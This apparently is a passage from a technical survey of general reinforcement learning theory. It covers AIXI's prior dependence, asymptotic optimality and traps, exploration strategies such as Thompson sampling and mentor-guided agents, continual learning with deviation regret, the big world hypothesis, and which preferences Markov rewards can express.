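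If the agent counts rewards only up to a fixed last step m, there is even a prior under which all policies have the same expected total reward. When there are two actions, for example, the reference machine can use the first m bits of each program to decide when to swap them, making the swap at step k if the k-th bit is 1. Under the prior, these bits are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, so at each step the environment is equally likely to receive either action, whichever one the agent chooses.

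Leike and Hutter regard such machines as unnatural, but they have no definition of "natural" that excludes them. Requiring that programs for an ordinary machine also run on the new one with little translation would not rule out the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01, where translation takes only seven extra bits. The requirement would also depend on first choosing an ordinary machine, which was the original problem.

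### The two-door trap

A standard that avoids priors is to do as well in the long run as an agent that knew the environment from the start. Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, call a policy self-optimising for a class of environments if its long-run average reward is the highest achievable in each of them. If a class has such a policy, the Bayes-optimal policy for that class is also self-optimising.

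The class of all computable environments has none, because it contains irreversible choices like the one in Kosoy's example. That choice is like one between two doors that lock behind the agent. In world L, the left door leads to a reward of 1 at every step and the right door to 0. In world R, the rewards are swapped. An agent that picks the left door with probability q has a value of q in L and 1 − q in R.

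The two values always add up to 1, so no policy can be worth more than ½ in both worlds, whereas an agent that knew which world it was in would get 1 in either. After m steps, the agent's regret is at least m/2 in one of the worlds. If these were the only two possibilities, AIXI's choice would depend on the programming language, because that determines which world has the shorter program.

### Doing as well as possible from here on

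Asymptotic optimality is less strict. It compares the agent's value at each step with the best value achievable from its current history, so irreversible losses don't count. An agent behind the wrong door meets this standard immediately, because every policy earns 0 there. Lattimore and Hutter define a policy as strongly asymptotically optimal if its shortfall tends to zero in every environment in the class, and weakly asymptotically optimal if its average shortfall does. The weak version allows infinitely many serious mistakes, as long as the fraction of time they take up tends to zero.

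Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal over all computable environments, for any computable discount function. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the environment always gives reward ½ for "up" and 0 for "down". If value is the discounted average of future rewards, the best value is 0.5, but an agent about to choose "down" three times in a row has a value of at most 0.9³ × ½ ≈ 0.36. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent's shortfall from the best value must tend to zero, so after some step T it never chooses "down" three times in a row again.

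We can now change the environment so that, after T, the third consecutive "down" and every later "down" earn 1. The agent never detects the change, and its value stays at ½ or less. Two steps without reward would have led to a reward of 1 on every later step, which is worth 0.9² = 0.81. For every policy, there is a changed environment of this kind in which it fails.

The proof assumes that the agent's future actions are certain, but an agent can explore at random. If it explores with probability 1/t at step t, it explores about 14 times on average in the first million steps and never stops for good, yet the reward it expects to lose by exploring at step t tends to zero. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, used randomness in this way to build Inq, an agent that is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments.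 They assume a bounded horizon, which means that the agent doesn't become ever more far-sighted. Geometric discounting satisfies this assumption.

Inq usually acts as a Bayes-optimal agent would. Sometimes it takes a step of an "expedition", a plan chosen to reveal as much as possible about which environment it is in. The probability of doing so is proportional to the information it expects to gain, up to a cap. Exploration gradually dies out because Inq's prior contains only a finite amount of uncertainty to resolve. Inq decides at every step whether to continue an expedition. If it committed to whole expeditions, its value would drop sharply each time it started one.

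Weak asymptotic optimality is possible without randomness, although Lattimore and Hutter's construction is easiest to describe with it. Their agent lists all deterministic computable environments and acts as if the first one that fits its history were true. With probability 1/n at step n, it begins a burst of random actions lasting about ln n steps. The bursts eventually become long enough to expose any error that matters under geometric discounting, but they take up only around 100 of the first million steps.

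This balance breaks down for an agent whose horizon grows in proportion to its age. With discount weights 1/(t(t + 1)), half of the agent's remaining weight at step t lies on rewards after about step 2t, so a large reward may be worth seeking even if unlocking it takes t steps of uninterrupted exploration. Repeated searches of that length use up a fixed share of the agent's life, but an agent that stops searching may miss the reward. Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal with these weights.

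AIXI also fails the weak standard because it stops exploring in some environments, as Laurent Orseau proved in 2010. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) illustrates this using a simpler Bayesian agent with γ = 0.9. Action 0 always earns ½. Action 1 earns 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability ½ to action 1 never earning 1, and probability 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each i ≥ 0.

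At step 0, action 1 already works with probability ¼. Trying it once is therefore worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × ½ = 0.5875, which is more than the 0.5 from never trying. If the agent instead tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that action 1 never works rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent stops trying, which is optimal under its prior. If action 1 starts working at step 1,000, the agent will earn half of what it could from then on.

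### Why thorough exploration is dangerous

The same paper shows that it may be wise for an agent to stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues prove that if a strongly asymptotically optimal agent acts in a suitable environment, then, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in their word, "incapacitated".

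The agent must be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. The true environment must be computable and satisfy the No Heaven Assumption, that the agent's value never comes arbitrarily close to 1, the value of receiving the maximum reward for ever. Destruction counts as accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed, computable plan would cause destruction with at least some minimum probability. For example, a robot may regularly pass a cliff that it could step off.

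The proof shows that the agent must try everything. Suppose the robot stepped off the cliff only n times and survived each time. Its experience would be the same in an environment that matches the true one except that stepping off for the (n + 1)th time brings the maximum reward for ever. In that environment, the robot could always get a value of 1 by stepping off again, but its own value would stay clearly below 1, so it would not be asymptotically optimal.

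The robot must therefore keep stepping off the cliff for as long as it keeps passing the cliff. If each fall has a 1% chance of destroying it, its chance of surviving 500 falls is less than 1%, and its chance of surviving for ever is zero. For weakly asymptotically optimal agents, the result covers dangers they meet in a positive share of their steps. Cohen and colleagues add that all known asymptotically optimal agents explore this way even where the No Heaven Assumption fails.

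"Incapacitated" is a strong word for an agent that cannot destroy itself, and Cohen and colleagues concede that it would not suit a chess program. They have in mind agents in the real world, where so many ordinary objects are dangerous that an agent with no access to them would lose most of its abilities. The theorem also doesn't specify how long any of this takes.

One alternative to an asymptotically optimal agent is Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. It does this more often when it expects to learn more. If its horizon is bounded and its hypotheses include the mentor's policy, Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor and almost never needs to hand over control. This guarantee is much weaker than asymptotic optimality, because the mentor may be far from optimal. But Mentee can learn about a danger, such as a cliff, without ever choosing to test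 it.

### Recoverable environments and Thompson sampling

Learning is safer in environments where mistakes can be undone. Ryabko and Hutter call an environment recoverable if the best long-run average reward is still achievable after any finite sequence of actions, a condition the two-door worlds don't meet.

Recovery must also be fast enough. Suppose that after a mistake at step k, the agent gets no reward for the next k steps. It can always recover, but by step 2k its average reward is at most half of the best possible, and an agent that keeps exploring will keep making such mistakes. Ryabko and Hutter therefore require that the loss caused by k bad actions be small compared with k. They prove that every countable class of such environments has a self-optimising policy. This policy aims for the average reward that its current hypothesis predicts it can get, and occasionally tests hypotheses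 that predict more.

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) uses a similar condition for discounted rewards. It compares an agent that acts optimally from the start with one that may act in any way before step t but acts optimally from then on. An environment is recoverable if the difference between the two agents' expected values at step t tends to zero as t grows.

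This is very demanding under geometric discounting. Suppose bad actions can leave the agent five steps away from a steady source of reward. With γ = 0.9, the agent loses 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% of its value, regardless of the step at which this happens. With the discount weights e^(−√t)/√t, the agent becomes more far-sighted over time, and by step 10,000 the same delay reduces its value by about 2.5%.

Thompson sampling, which barely helped the agent with the wrong prior in Aryal and colleagues' experiment, does well by this long-run standard. In this version, the agent follows the optimal policy for the environment it has drawn until nearly all of its current discount weight has passed, then draws again. If a false hypothesis predicts too much reward, the agent will eventually act on it and discover the error. The posterior probability of the true environment never falls to zero, so the agent also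 keeps returning to the optimal policy for that environment.

Leike and colleagues prove that if the true environment belongs to a countable class, the expected shortfall of Thompson sampling over that class tends to zero. This holds even in environments with traps, because the shortfall is measured from the agent's current history. They also prove that average regret per step tends to zero if the environment is recoverable and the discount function's horizon grows more slowly than time. Regret compares the agent with one that acted well from the start, so under these conditions the agent's early mistakes stop mattering.

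*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* points out that without recoverability, even the optimal policy can have regret that grows in proportion to time. This is because regret is calculated from undiscounted rewards. For the skipper with γ = 0.7, the optimal policy is to fish with the old boat for ever, but after m weeks the skipper will have earned m − 6 less than by refitting at once.

Thompson sampling is not strongly asymptotically optimal, because it sticks to each chosen policy for a while even when the policy turns out to be bad. Cohen and colleagues list it as weakly asymptotically optimal, but Leike and colleagues left that question open. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends adding Thompson sampling to AIXI to remedy too little exploration.

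Thompson sampling can lose more reward than a Bayes-optimal agent while it explores. Leike and colleagues describe a bandit in which one arm is known to give a reward slightly below 1, while one of n other arms gives exactly 1 and the rest give nothing. Suppose there are 100 other arms and the known arm gives 0.99. Over 100 steps, a Bayes-optimal agent pulls the known arm every time and loses 1 in total compared with always pulling the best arm. Thompson sampling tries the other arms until it finds the best one, and loses about 50.

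### When a hypothesis stops predicting

AIXI's list also contains programs that may stop making predictions. No algorithm can remove them, because none can determine for every program whether it will always produce an answer. Such a program might give rain a probability of 0.5 and sunshine 0.3, then run forever without assigning the remaining 0.2. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) examines two interpretations of this missing probability.

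The missing 0.2 is usually interpreted as the probability that the agent dies and receives no further reward. Wyeth and Hutter suggest that it could equally represent ignorance, where the agent's life continues but the hypothesis doesn't specify how. The hypothesis then represents a set of probability distributions, one for each way of filling the gap, much like an infra-Bayesian hypothesis. They score policies with the Choquet integral, which here equals the expected return under the worst distribution in the set.

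The choice can reverse the agent's decision. In one example, action 1 gives a reward of 1 and action 2 a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes action 2 there is a probability of ½ that predictions stop before the reward arrives. The discount weights are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on.

| Policy | Value if the gap means death | Value if the gap means ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always action 2 | 2/3 | 4/3 |

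If the gap means death, the reward of 2 at step t has weight (½)ᵗ and arrives with probability (½)ᵗ, so the expected total is 2 × (¼ + 1/16 + …) = 2/3. If the gap means ignorance, the worst continuation is a reward of 1 at every step, because this environment has no lower reward. The agent is then guaranteed a total of 1 and earns another ⅓ on average before predictions stop.

When 0 is a possible reward and none are negative, as in standard AIXI, the worst continuation is 0 for ever, which is the same as death, so the two interpretations agree. They differ when rewards can be negative. Under the first interpretation, an agent that expects only negative rewards would want to die, while under the second, the worst continuation is more negative rewards. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that these gaps correspond to real chances of death. They also acknowledge that ignorance alone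 doesn't justify assuming the worst.

### How much of this a computer can do

AIXI is not computable, and neither is any deterministic policy that is asymptotically optimal over all computable environments, even in the weak sense. Lattimore and Hutter prove the second claim by supposing that a program computes such a policy. An environment could then run the same program to predict the agent's next action, and give a reward of 0 for that action and 1 for any other. The agent would earn 0 at every step while the best policy earned 1. Such an environment is about as complex as the agent, so this result need not matter in environments that aren't adversarial.

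AIXI can be approximated in a weak sense. For any margin of error, there is an algorithm that keeps revising its choice of action and eventually settles on one within that margin of the best, but there is no general way to tell when it has settled. Hutter constructed a computable version, AIXItl, that outperforms, in a precise sense, every agent whose program has at most l bits and takes at most t units of time per step. AIXItl needs time of the order of t × 2ˡ per step, which for programs of only 100 bits is about 10³⁰ times the limit t.

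Leike and Hutter prove that computable policies can come arbitrarily close to the maximum Legg-Hutter score. With γ = 0.9, for example, the first 44 steps carry more than 99% of the discount weight, so a policy that copies AIXI for 44 steps and then acts arbitrarily scores within 0.01 of the maximum. Such a policy needs only a finite table of AIXI's responses to every history up to that length. The proof uses tables of this kind but gives no way to calculate their entries.

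## Environments that never repeat and are larger than the agent

Asymptotic optimality doesn't penalise an agent for irreversible losses, but it still compares the agent with the best policy from its current history. Outside games and simulators, an agent can rarely find out what that policy would earn. A chess program can play the same opening a thousand times and average the results, but a skipper who tries a new fishing ground in spring can't go back to the start of that spring and try the old one.

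A history process is an environment rule μ with no further assumptions. No state, hidden or visible, has to recur, and the environment need not reset. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi point out in *Position* (2026) that once a history has occurred, the agent can never feed it back into the environment, because every later response follows a longer history.

A policy still has an expected return in such an environment, but that return is an average over trajectories, and the agent sees only one. Average reward can be calculated from one long run, but it is a poor measure of the agent's skill unless the agent can recover from wherever it goes. In the previous section's example of two locking doors, a poor learner that happens to pick the right door has a higher average than a good learner that picks the wrong one.

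### Four assumptions that depend on one another

*Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Bowling and Elelimy, 2025) traces the problem to four common assumptions. Researchers model the environment as an MDP, usually one where the agent can return to every state. They treat a fixed product, such as an optimal policy, as the goal of learning. They measure success by expected total reward, and test agents in episodes that return to the start.

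Each of the four assumptions makes the others seem natural. Someone who wants an optimal policy needs a model in which one exists and an agent can learn it, and such an MDP meets both conditions. Episodes provide repeated, independent samples of the return, so expected return is easy to measure. Episodic tests also have a clear best policy, so finding it looks like the point of learning. A researcher who drops one assumption therefore tends to need it again to make sense of the other three.

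Continual reinforcement learning, in which learning never ends, calls all four into question. The environments of interest must not let the agent find an optimal policy and keep it, because learning would then end. Learning has to continue because the world changes unpredictably, or is so complex that it seems to, and neither case fits the stable rules of an MDP. Real situations don't recur, so nobody can sample the return repeatedly from the same start. Tests with resets hide these problems because they let an agent stop learning without doing worse.

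An optimal policy on histories can exist in a history process, because Leike's conditions for an optimal policy can all hold there. However, the agent lacks an optimal policy simple enough to represent, and a way to measure how far it falls short of one. Some work on continual learning still uses MDPs. For example, Rojas and Lee (2025), in *Ergodic Risk Measures*, base their case study on an average-reward MDP.

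Benchmarks for this setting are scarce. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) notes that even EARL, a benchmark with long stretches of autonomous learning, sometimes returns the agent to its initial conditions. Jelly Bean World, which generates an endless world as the agent explores, avoids this, but few researchers use it.

### Regret in the worlds the agent reaches

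*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, by Abel and colleagues, left open how to evaluate an agent once optimality is no longer the goal. Bowling and Elelimy propose judging the agent by how well it has adapted to the situations it actually meets. Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues (2025) develop this proposal in a longer version of Bowling and Elelimy's paper.

Every history h that the agent reaches starts a new environment, which they call a world. It responds to whatever happens next as the original environment would after h:

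μₕ(o, r | h′, a) = μ(o, r | hh′, a),

where hh′ is h followed by h′. The agent has a limited set of policies Π and a learning rule σ that picks one of them after each history. A deviation φ is a systematic change that turns each policy the rule picks into another policy in Π. It might change the action in one situation, or shift all the weights of a neural network in the same way. An external deviation replaces every policy with the same fixed one.

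The deviation regret over T steps is

ρ(φ) = (1/T) Σ ( E[Gₜ | φ(σ), hₜ₋₁] − E[Gₜ | σ, hₜ₋₁] ),

where the sum runs over steps t from 1 to T, and

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹rₜ₊H₋₁

is the return over the next H steps. At each history the agent actually reached, the formula compares what it would have earned from there with the deviation and without it. Discounting starts afresh in each world, so late worlds count as much as early ones. The agent is hindsight rational for a set of deviations if, in the long run, none of them keeps a positive regret. The term comes from *Hindsight and Sequential Rationality of Correlated Play* (2020), where it describes learners who play the same game over and over.

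Elelimy and colleagues illustrate the measure with two states and γ = ½. Staying gives a reward of 2 per step in the better state, where the agent starts, and 1 per step in the worse state. Switching between them always carries a penalty of 10. The agent doesn't know these numbers, and never switching would forgo a lot of reward if the other state were much better. Suppose it switches once to find out and then stays in the worse state forever. The table compares this behaviour with the deviation "always stay", with no limit on H.

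| Agent's situation | Agent's return | Return with the deviation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step, in the better state | −10 + ½ × 2 = −9 | 4 | 13 |
| Every later step, in the worse state | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The deviation regret is 13/T, which tends to zero. Going back would be worth −10 + ½ × 4 = −8, so the agent is right to stay. An agent that discounts less, with γ above 11/12, should go back. At γ = 0.95, staying in the worse state is worth 20 and returning is worth −10 + 0.95 × 40 = 28, so the agent would have a regret of 8 at every step until it returned.

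### Objections to deviation regret

The formula includes returns that the agent never received, but Bowling and Elelimy argue that an agent that acts partly at random can estimate them. Suppose it chooses A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, and the deviation always chooses B. Counting each reward that follows B five times and ignoring those that follow A gives the right average, because 0.2 × 5 = 1. Over several steps, these weights multiply. Elelimy and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true deviation regret if the agent always takes every action with at least some fixed probability c above zero.

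With this reply, a reliable estimate may need an enormous amount of data, because the weights can be as large as 1/cᴴ, which is ten billion for c = 0.1 and H = 10. Constant exploration also causes regret. In the two-state example with γ = ½, an agent that switches with probability 0.01 at every step always has a regret of at least 0.2 against "always stay". The agent can measure its deviation regret but can't bring it to zero unless the deviations are also required to include exploration.

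A deeper objection is that an agent that had followed the deviation all along would have encountered different worlds. Policy regret, a measure that accounts for this, compares the agent's return of 2 in the two-state example with the 4 it could have had by never switching, and the difference never shrinks. Elelimy and colleagues see no point in judging an agent in the worse state by what was possible before it left the better one. Deviation regret instead measures how much the agent would prefer to have applied the change in the worlds it actually encountered, and they point to reinforcement learning methods that already evaluate one policy from the states another has visited. Critics say that such a comparison has no natural interpretation when the environment reacts to the agent, but Elelimy and colleagues call this debatable.

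The horizon H determines how much of the agent's influence on later worlds counts. *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (Dong, Van Roy and Zhou, 2021) describes a service station whose flow of customers depends on the longest of its last twelve service times. Fast service costs money immediately, but the station's reputation recovers fully only after twelve fast services. If H is short, the deviation "always serve fast" may look like a pure loss, and an agent that always serves slowly would seem well adapted.

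Deviation regret also cannot rank agents. Elelimy and colleagues imagine an environment in which the agent first chooses left or right without knowing where either leads. Left leads to endless rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who always plays rock, and right leads to endless games of Go against a strong but imperfect player. An agent that goes left and learns to play paper may have the same deviation regret as one that goes right and slowly masters Go, even though they faced different problems. Bowling and Elelimy accept this as a fair objection, but think that a partial ranking may be possible and that leaderboards may still need expected return. In this environment, though, expected return would favour whichever agent happened to go left.

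The longer version of the paper also raises the concern that agents could score well by moving to a place where there is nothing to learn. Elelimy and colleagues suggest letting H grow slowly, so that leaving such a place eventually counts as a better deviation. This doesn't help with a trap, because once the agent has gone through the wrong door, no deviation earns more. Deviation regret therefore doesn't penalise the agent for having entered the trap, and neither does asymptotic optimality.

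The measure is more useful for diagnosing a learner that has failed. Elelimy and colleagues removed the resets from a simulated swimming robot and trained it with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, in ten runs of 50 million steps. In every run, the agent learned for a while and then collapsed, all within about 20 million steps. A fall in average reward would have shown the collapse, but not whether the agent could have done better. To test that, the researchers used saved copies of the agent's network as deviations. After the collapse, the best copy almost always had a higher return than the agent when both were measured from the same points in the run, so the network could represent a better policy that the learning algorithm had failed to keep.

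### The big world hypothesis

In 2024, Javed and Sutton put forward the big world hypothesis, that the world is far more complex than anything an agent in it can represent. In such a world, the agent will see changes it can't predict even if the rules never change, and it may do better to keep adjusting a rough policy than to settle on one. The hypothesis doesn't apply to every task. Behdin and colleagues mention, for example, a program that has solved checkers and has nothing left to learn.

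A mathematical version of the hypothesis has to specify what makes the agent small, and most researchers have done this by limiting the agent directly.

Dong and colleagues study an agent that cannot store its growing history. It instead keeps an agent state, a summary that it updates after each action and observation. At the service station, the part of this summary that describes the current situation might record only whether a customer is present. The summary need not have the Markov property, and here it doesn't, because it omits the station's reputation. The distortion, Δ, measures what the summary loses. It is the largest difference in an action's best achievable discounted value between two histories with the same summary.

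Good behaviour then means doing nearly as well as the best policy that uses only the summary, and reaching that level in a reasonable time. The agent that Dong and colleagues design is a version of Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each summary state. It starts with optimistic estimates and plans further ahead as it gathers data. Its long-run average reward comes within 4Δ of the best that any policy can achieve, while in some environments even the best policy based on the summary falls short by Δ. If Δ = 0, its total regret after T steps grows at most like

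(√(SA) + τ) T^(4/5),

apart from logarithmic factors and terms that matter less as T grows. S is the number of summary states and A the number of actions. The averaging time τ describes the best policy based on the summary. It is the most by which that policy's expected total reward can differ from its long-run average times the number of steps, whatever the starting history. For the skipper who refits the old boat at once, τ is 6.

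The size of the environment does not appear in this bound, so a small agent can become competent in an arbitrarily complex world. But learning may be slow, since a tenfold reduction in average regret can take 100,000 times as many steps. The bound also requires τ to be finite, so the policy must be able to regain its long-run average reward after any history, which no policy can do with the two locking doors.

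Abel and colleagues limit the policies the agent can hold at any one time to a set they call a basis, which might contain every setting of the weights in a particular neural network. The agent stops learning if, after some possible history, it acts like one member of the basis forever. A problem counts as continual reinforcement learning if none of the best agents ever stops learning, so no member of the basis is optimal.

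Suppose that fish gather at either a northern or a southern ground and move to the other with probability 0.001 each day. A trip earns 1 if the skipper picks the right ground and 0 otherwise. A skipper who always visits the same ground averages 0.5, while one who goes wherever the fish were yesterday averages 0.999. If the basis contains only "always north" and "always south", the best skippers never stop switching between them, so the problem is continual. If the basis also contains "go where the fish were yesterday", the same behaviour counts as following one fixed policy. This environment is a small POMDP in which every situation recurs, so continual learning in this sense doesn't require a world that never repeats.

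Abel and colleagues tested a similar case with ten grid worlds that replaced one another at the same rate. A Q-learning agent that kept adjusting its estimates by a constant fraction earned more reward than one whose adjustments shrank to zero. Abel and colleagues accept that their definition depends on the basis, but argue that any definition of "learning" needs some point of reference, and that in practice hardware and network design determine the basis. Under this definition the best agents keep learning, but their goal is still to maximise whatever performance measure the designer has chosen, and learning earns no reward by itself.

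A third limit is on computation. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines the agent's goal as maximising average reward with limited computing power. Regret per step then typically never falls to zero, because the agent can't process everything that would help it. In the published version, Kumar and colleagues (2025) note that such limits can make it worthwhile for an agent to keep adapting forever, even in an environment whose rules never change.

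### An agent inside the computation

In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) object that limits imposed on an agent can be arbitrary and hard to measure. They add that such limits may reduce the benefit of making networks larger, a major source of progress in machine learning. They instead place the agent inside its environment, so the environment is always larger than the agent.

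Lewandowski and colleagues model the environment as a computation that can run any algorithm and applies the same local rule everywhere. One example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its immediate surroundings. An agent is a finite region of such an environment that reads inputs, updates its internal state and writes outputs. They prove that, under a condition on the region's boundary, the agent faces a POMDP with countably infinitely many states. A larger agent can do more, but some behaviour will always be beyond its capacity.

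Lewandowski and colleagues also replace reward with a new objective, interactivity:

I = K(future) − K(future | past).

K(future) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the agent's next T inputs and outputs, and K(future | past) is their complexity when the program that generates them also receives the earlier ones. High interactivity requires behaviour that is complex but predictable from the agent's past. Suppose the agent has two possible actions and its input never changes. If it repeats one action 1,000 times, it scores close to zero because its behaviour is simple. If it chooses each of 1,000 actions by tossing a coin, it also scores close to zero, because the past doesn't help to predict the tosses. But if it repeats a sequence of 1,000 actions that it chose earlier by coin toss, it scores nearly 1,000 bits.

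K is not computable, so the practical version uses prediction errors. It compares a predictor that keeps learning with a frozen copy, and the score is how much learning reduces the squared error. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent maximising this score is limited by its capacity, and that if it stops learning, it does worse than it could. The second result is nearly true by definition, because once learning stops the two predictors are identical and the score is zero.

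They tested the objective on agents that observe only their own actions. A deep network with only linear layers sustained its interactivity by producing a slowly changing wave of actions, and larger versions scored higher. A standard nonlinear network collapsed into actions with no predictable pattern.

Behaviour can be good in this model without earning any reward. If the best policy for a skipper is to fish in the same place every week, following it gives almost no interactivity, however large the catch. Lewandowski and colleagues speculate that an agent that can sustain a given level of interactivity could learn any behaviour of equal or lower interactivity, including the behaviour that maximises reward. They don't prove this, so their theorems don't yet show that a reward-maximising agent in a big world must keep learning.

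## Which preferences over futures a reward can express

In almost every model so far, the rewards are given and the problem is to find the policy that collects the most. A designer instead starts with a view about which futures are better and has to find rewards that make an agent act on it. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that suitable rewards always exist, because "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward.

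*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) splits the hypothesis into the questions of what counts as a task and which tasks a reward can express. The hypothesis is false if any ranking of policies counts as a task, but a narrower definition can make it true. Much of the debate is therefore about which preferences over futures are allowed.

### What a reward means

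Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare goals to sentences, which have both a form and a meaning. In reinforcement learning, the form of a goal is a number for each experience and a rule for combining the numbers. The goal's meaning is the set of preferences over behaviour that results, so a reward of 7 means nothing by itself.

Different rewards can therefore express the same preferences. Paying the skipper in cents instead of euros multiplies every reward by 100 but changes no preference. Adding 1 to each weekly reward also changes no preference if the skipper fishes for ever, because every policy gains the same 1/(1 − γ). But if the skipper can retire and earn 0 from then on, the extra 1 can turn a loss of 0.5 a week into a gain and make fishing better than retiring. Preferences also depend on γ. With the same weekly rewards, the skipper with the old boat preferred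 fishing at γ = 0.7 and a refit at γ = 0.9.

### Four axioms for choice under uncertainty

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) begins with preferences over probability distributions on finite histories. These histories contain only observations and actions, because the designer still has to find the rewards. The admissible preferences satisfy four axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proposed in the 1940s. Let A, B and C be three distributions, such as those over the fishing seasons that might follow from each of three plans.

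1. Completeness: the agent prefers A to B, prefers B to A, or is indifferent. It cannot decline to compare them.
2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a toss of the same coin between B and C, however the coin is weighted.
4. Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.

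Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when one can give each history h a utility u(h) such that the agent always prefers the higher expected utility. Continuity makes it possible to assign these utilities. If a good history has utility 1 and a bad one has utility 0, then a history that is as good as a 70% chance of the good one and a 30% chance of the bad one has utility 0.7. Independence allows one to average these utilities.

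These axioms are open to dispute. Bowling and colleagues mention that justice and mercy may not be comparable values, which would violate completeness. People also break the axioms in experiments, but Bowling and colleagues reply that a person's goals are distinct from the person's behaviour in pursuing them.

Limits on averages violate independence. Suppose a boat's owner wants the highest expected profit, provided that the expected catch of protected fish is at most 10 tonnes. Plan A yields a profit of 1 and a catch of 10 tonnes, plan B yields 4 and 11, and plan C yields 0 and 9. The owner prefers A to B, because B exceeds the limit. But a fair coin toss between B and C has an expected profit of 2 and exactly meets the limit, while a toss between A and C has an expected profit of 0.5. The owner therefore prefers the toss that includes B.

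If preferences satisfy all four axioms and rewards can depend on the whole history, the reward hypothesis holds trivially. The reward for each step is the increase in utility it brings, and these increases add up to the utility of the complete history. However, the agent might have to remember everything that has happened so far to work out its latest reward.

### The axiom that makes rewards add up

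A Markov reward depends only on the latest transition t, which here means the latest observation and action. To guarantee that one exists, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Write t·A for the distribution in which t happens first and a history drawn from A follows. The axiom requires that each transition t have a discount γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all A and B,

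1/(γ(t) + 1) (t·A) + γ(t)/(γ(t) + 1) B ~ 1/(γ(t) + 1) (t·B) + γ(t)/(γ(t) + 1) A.

The fractions are probabilities, and ~ means the agent is indifferent. For example, if γ(t) = 1, a fair coin decides between t·A and B on the left and between t·B and A on the right, and the agent does not mind which of A and B comes after the delay.

The axiom is easier to read in terms of utilities. Replacing each distribution with its expected utility, multiplying by γ(t) + 1 and rearranging gives

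u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)].

Putting t first thus multiplies the difference between any two futures by γ(t).

The reward follows in a few lines. Shift the utilities so that the empty history has utility 0, and let r(t) be the utility of t alone. Then take B to be the empty history and A to be a single history h:

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h).

Applying this equation repeatedly to the rest of the history gives

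u(t₁t₂t₃…) = r(t₁) + γ(t₁) r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂) r(t₃) + …

This is the usual return, except that the discount can vary between transitions. Conversely, any utility of this form satisfies all five axioms. Bowling and colleagues have formalised the theorem in the proof checker Lean.

A designer can work out r and γ from a person's choices. Suppose a skipper thinks one week's fishing is as good as a gamble that gives two weeks' fishing with probability 10/19 and none otherwise. If no fishing has utility 0 and one week has utility 1, two weeks have utility 1.9, so r = 1 and γ = 0.9. Three weeks must then have utility 1 + 0.9 × 1.9 = 2.71. If the skipper values three weeks at 3 instead, perhaps because that is long enough to pay off a debt, the fifth axiom fails and no Markov reward for a week's fishing fits.

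### A task that no Markov reward can express

Suppose a boat alternates weekly between a northern and a southern fishing ground forever, using nets or lines at each. The owner wants different gear on the two grounds but doesn't mind which ground gets the nets. Let N₁ and N₂ be the rewards for nets and lines in the north, and S₁ and S₂ the rewards for nets and lines in the south.

| North | South | Return over two weeks | Acceptable? |
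|---|---|---|---|
| Nets | Lines | N₁ + γS₂ | Yes |
| Lines | Nets | N₂ + γS₁ | Yes |
| Nets | Nets | N₁ + γS₁ | No |
| Lines | Lines | N₂ + γS₂ | No |

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to N₁ + N₂ + γ(S₁ + S₂), and so do those of the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies had higher returns than both unacceptable ones, their sum would be larger, so no Markov reward can separate the two pairs. Continuing for ever multiplies all four returns by 1/(1 − γ²), so the two sums remain equal.

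Abel and colleagues use an abstract version of this example to prove that no choice of discount factor or transition rule removes the problem. If actions affect which state comes next, the sums need not match. But if both acceptable policies are optimal, each kind of gear is optimal on each ground, so using the same gear on both is optimal too.

The owner's preferences violate only the fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Under this axiom, an earlier transition can shrink the difference between two futures but cannot reverse it. The owner, however, prefers lines to nets in the south if the boat used nets in the north, and nets to lines if it used lines there. The other four axioms hold because a history can have utility 1 if the boat uses different gear on the two grounds and 0 otherwise.

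Another of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples is less troubling. Two policies that differ only in what they do in a state the agent never reaches have the same value under every reward, so no reward can make one acceptable and the other not. Bowling and colleagues exclude such tasks because the two policies lead to the same futures.

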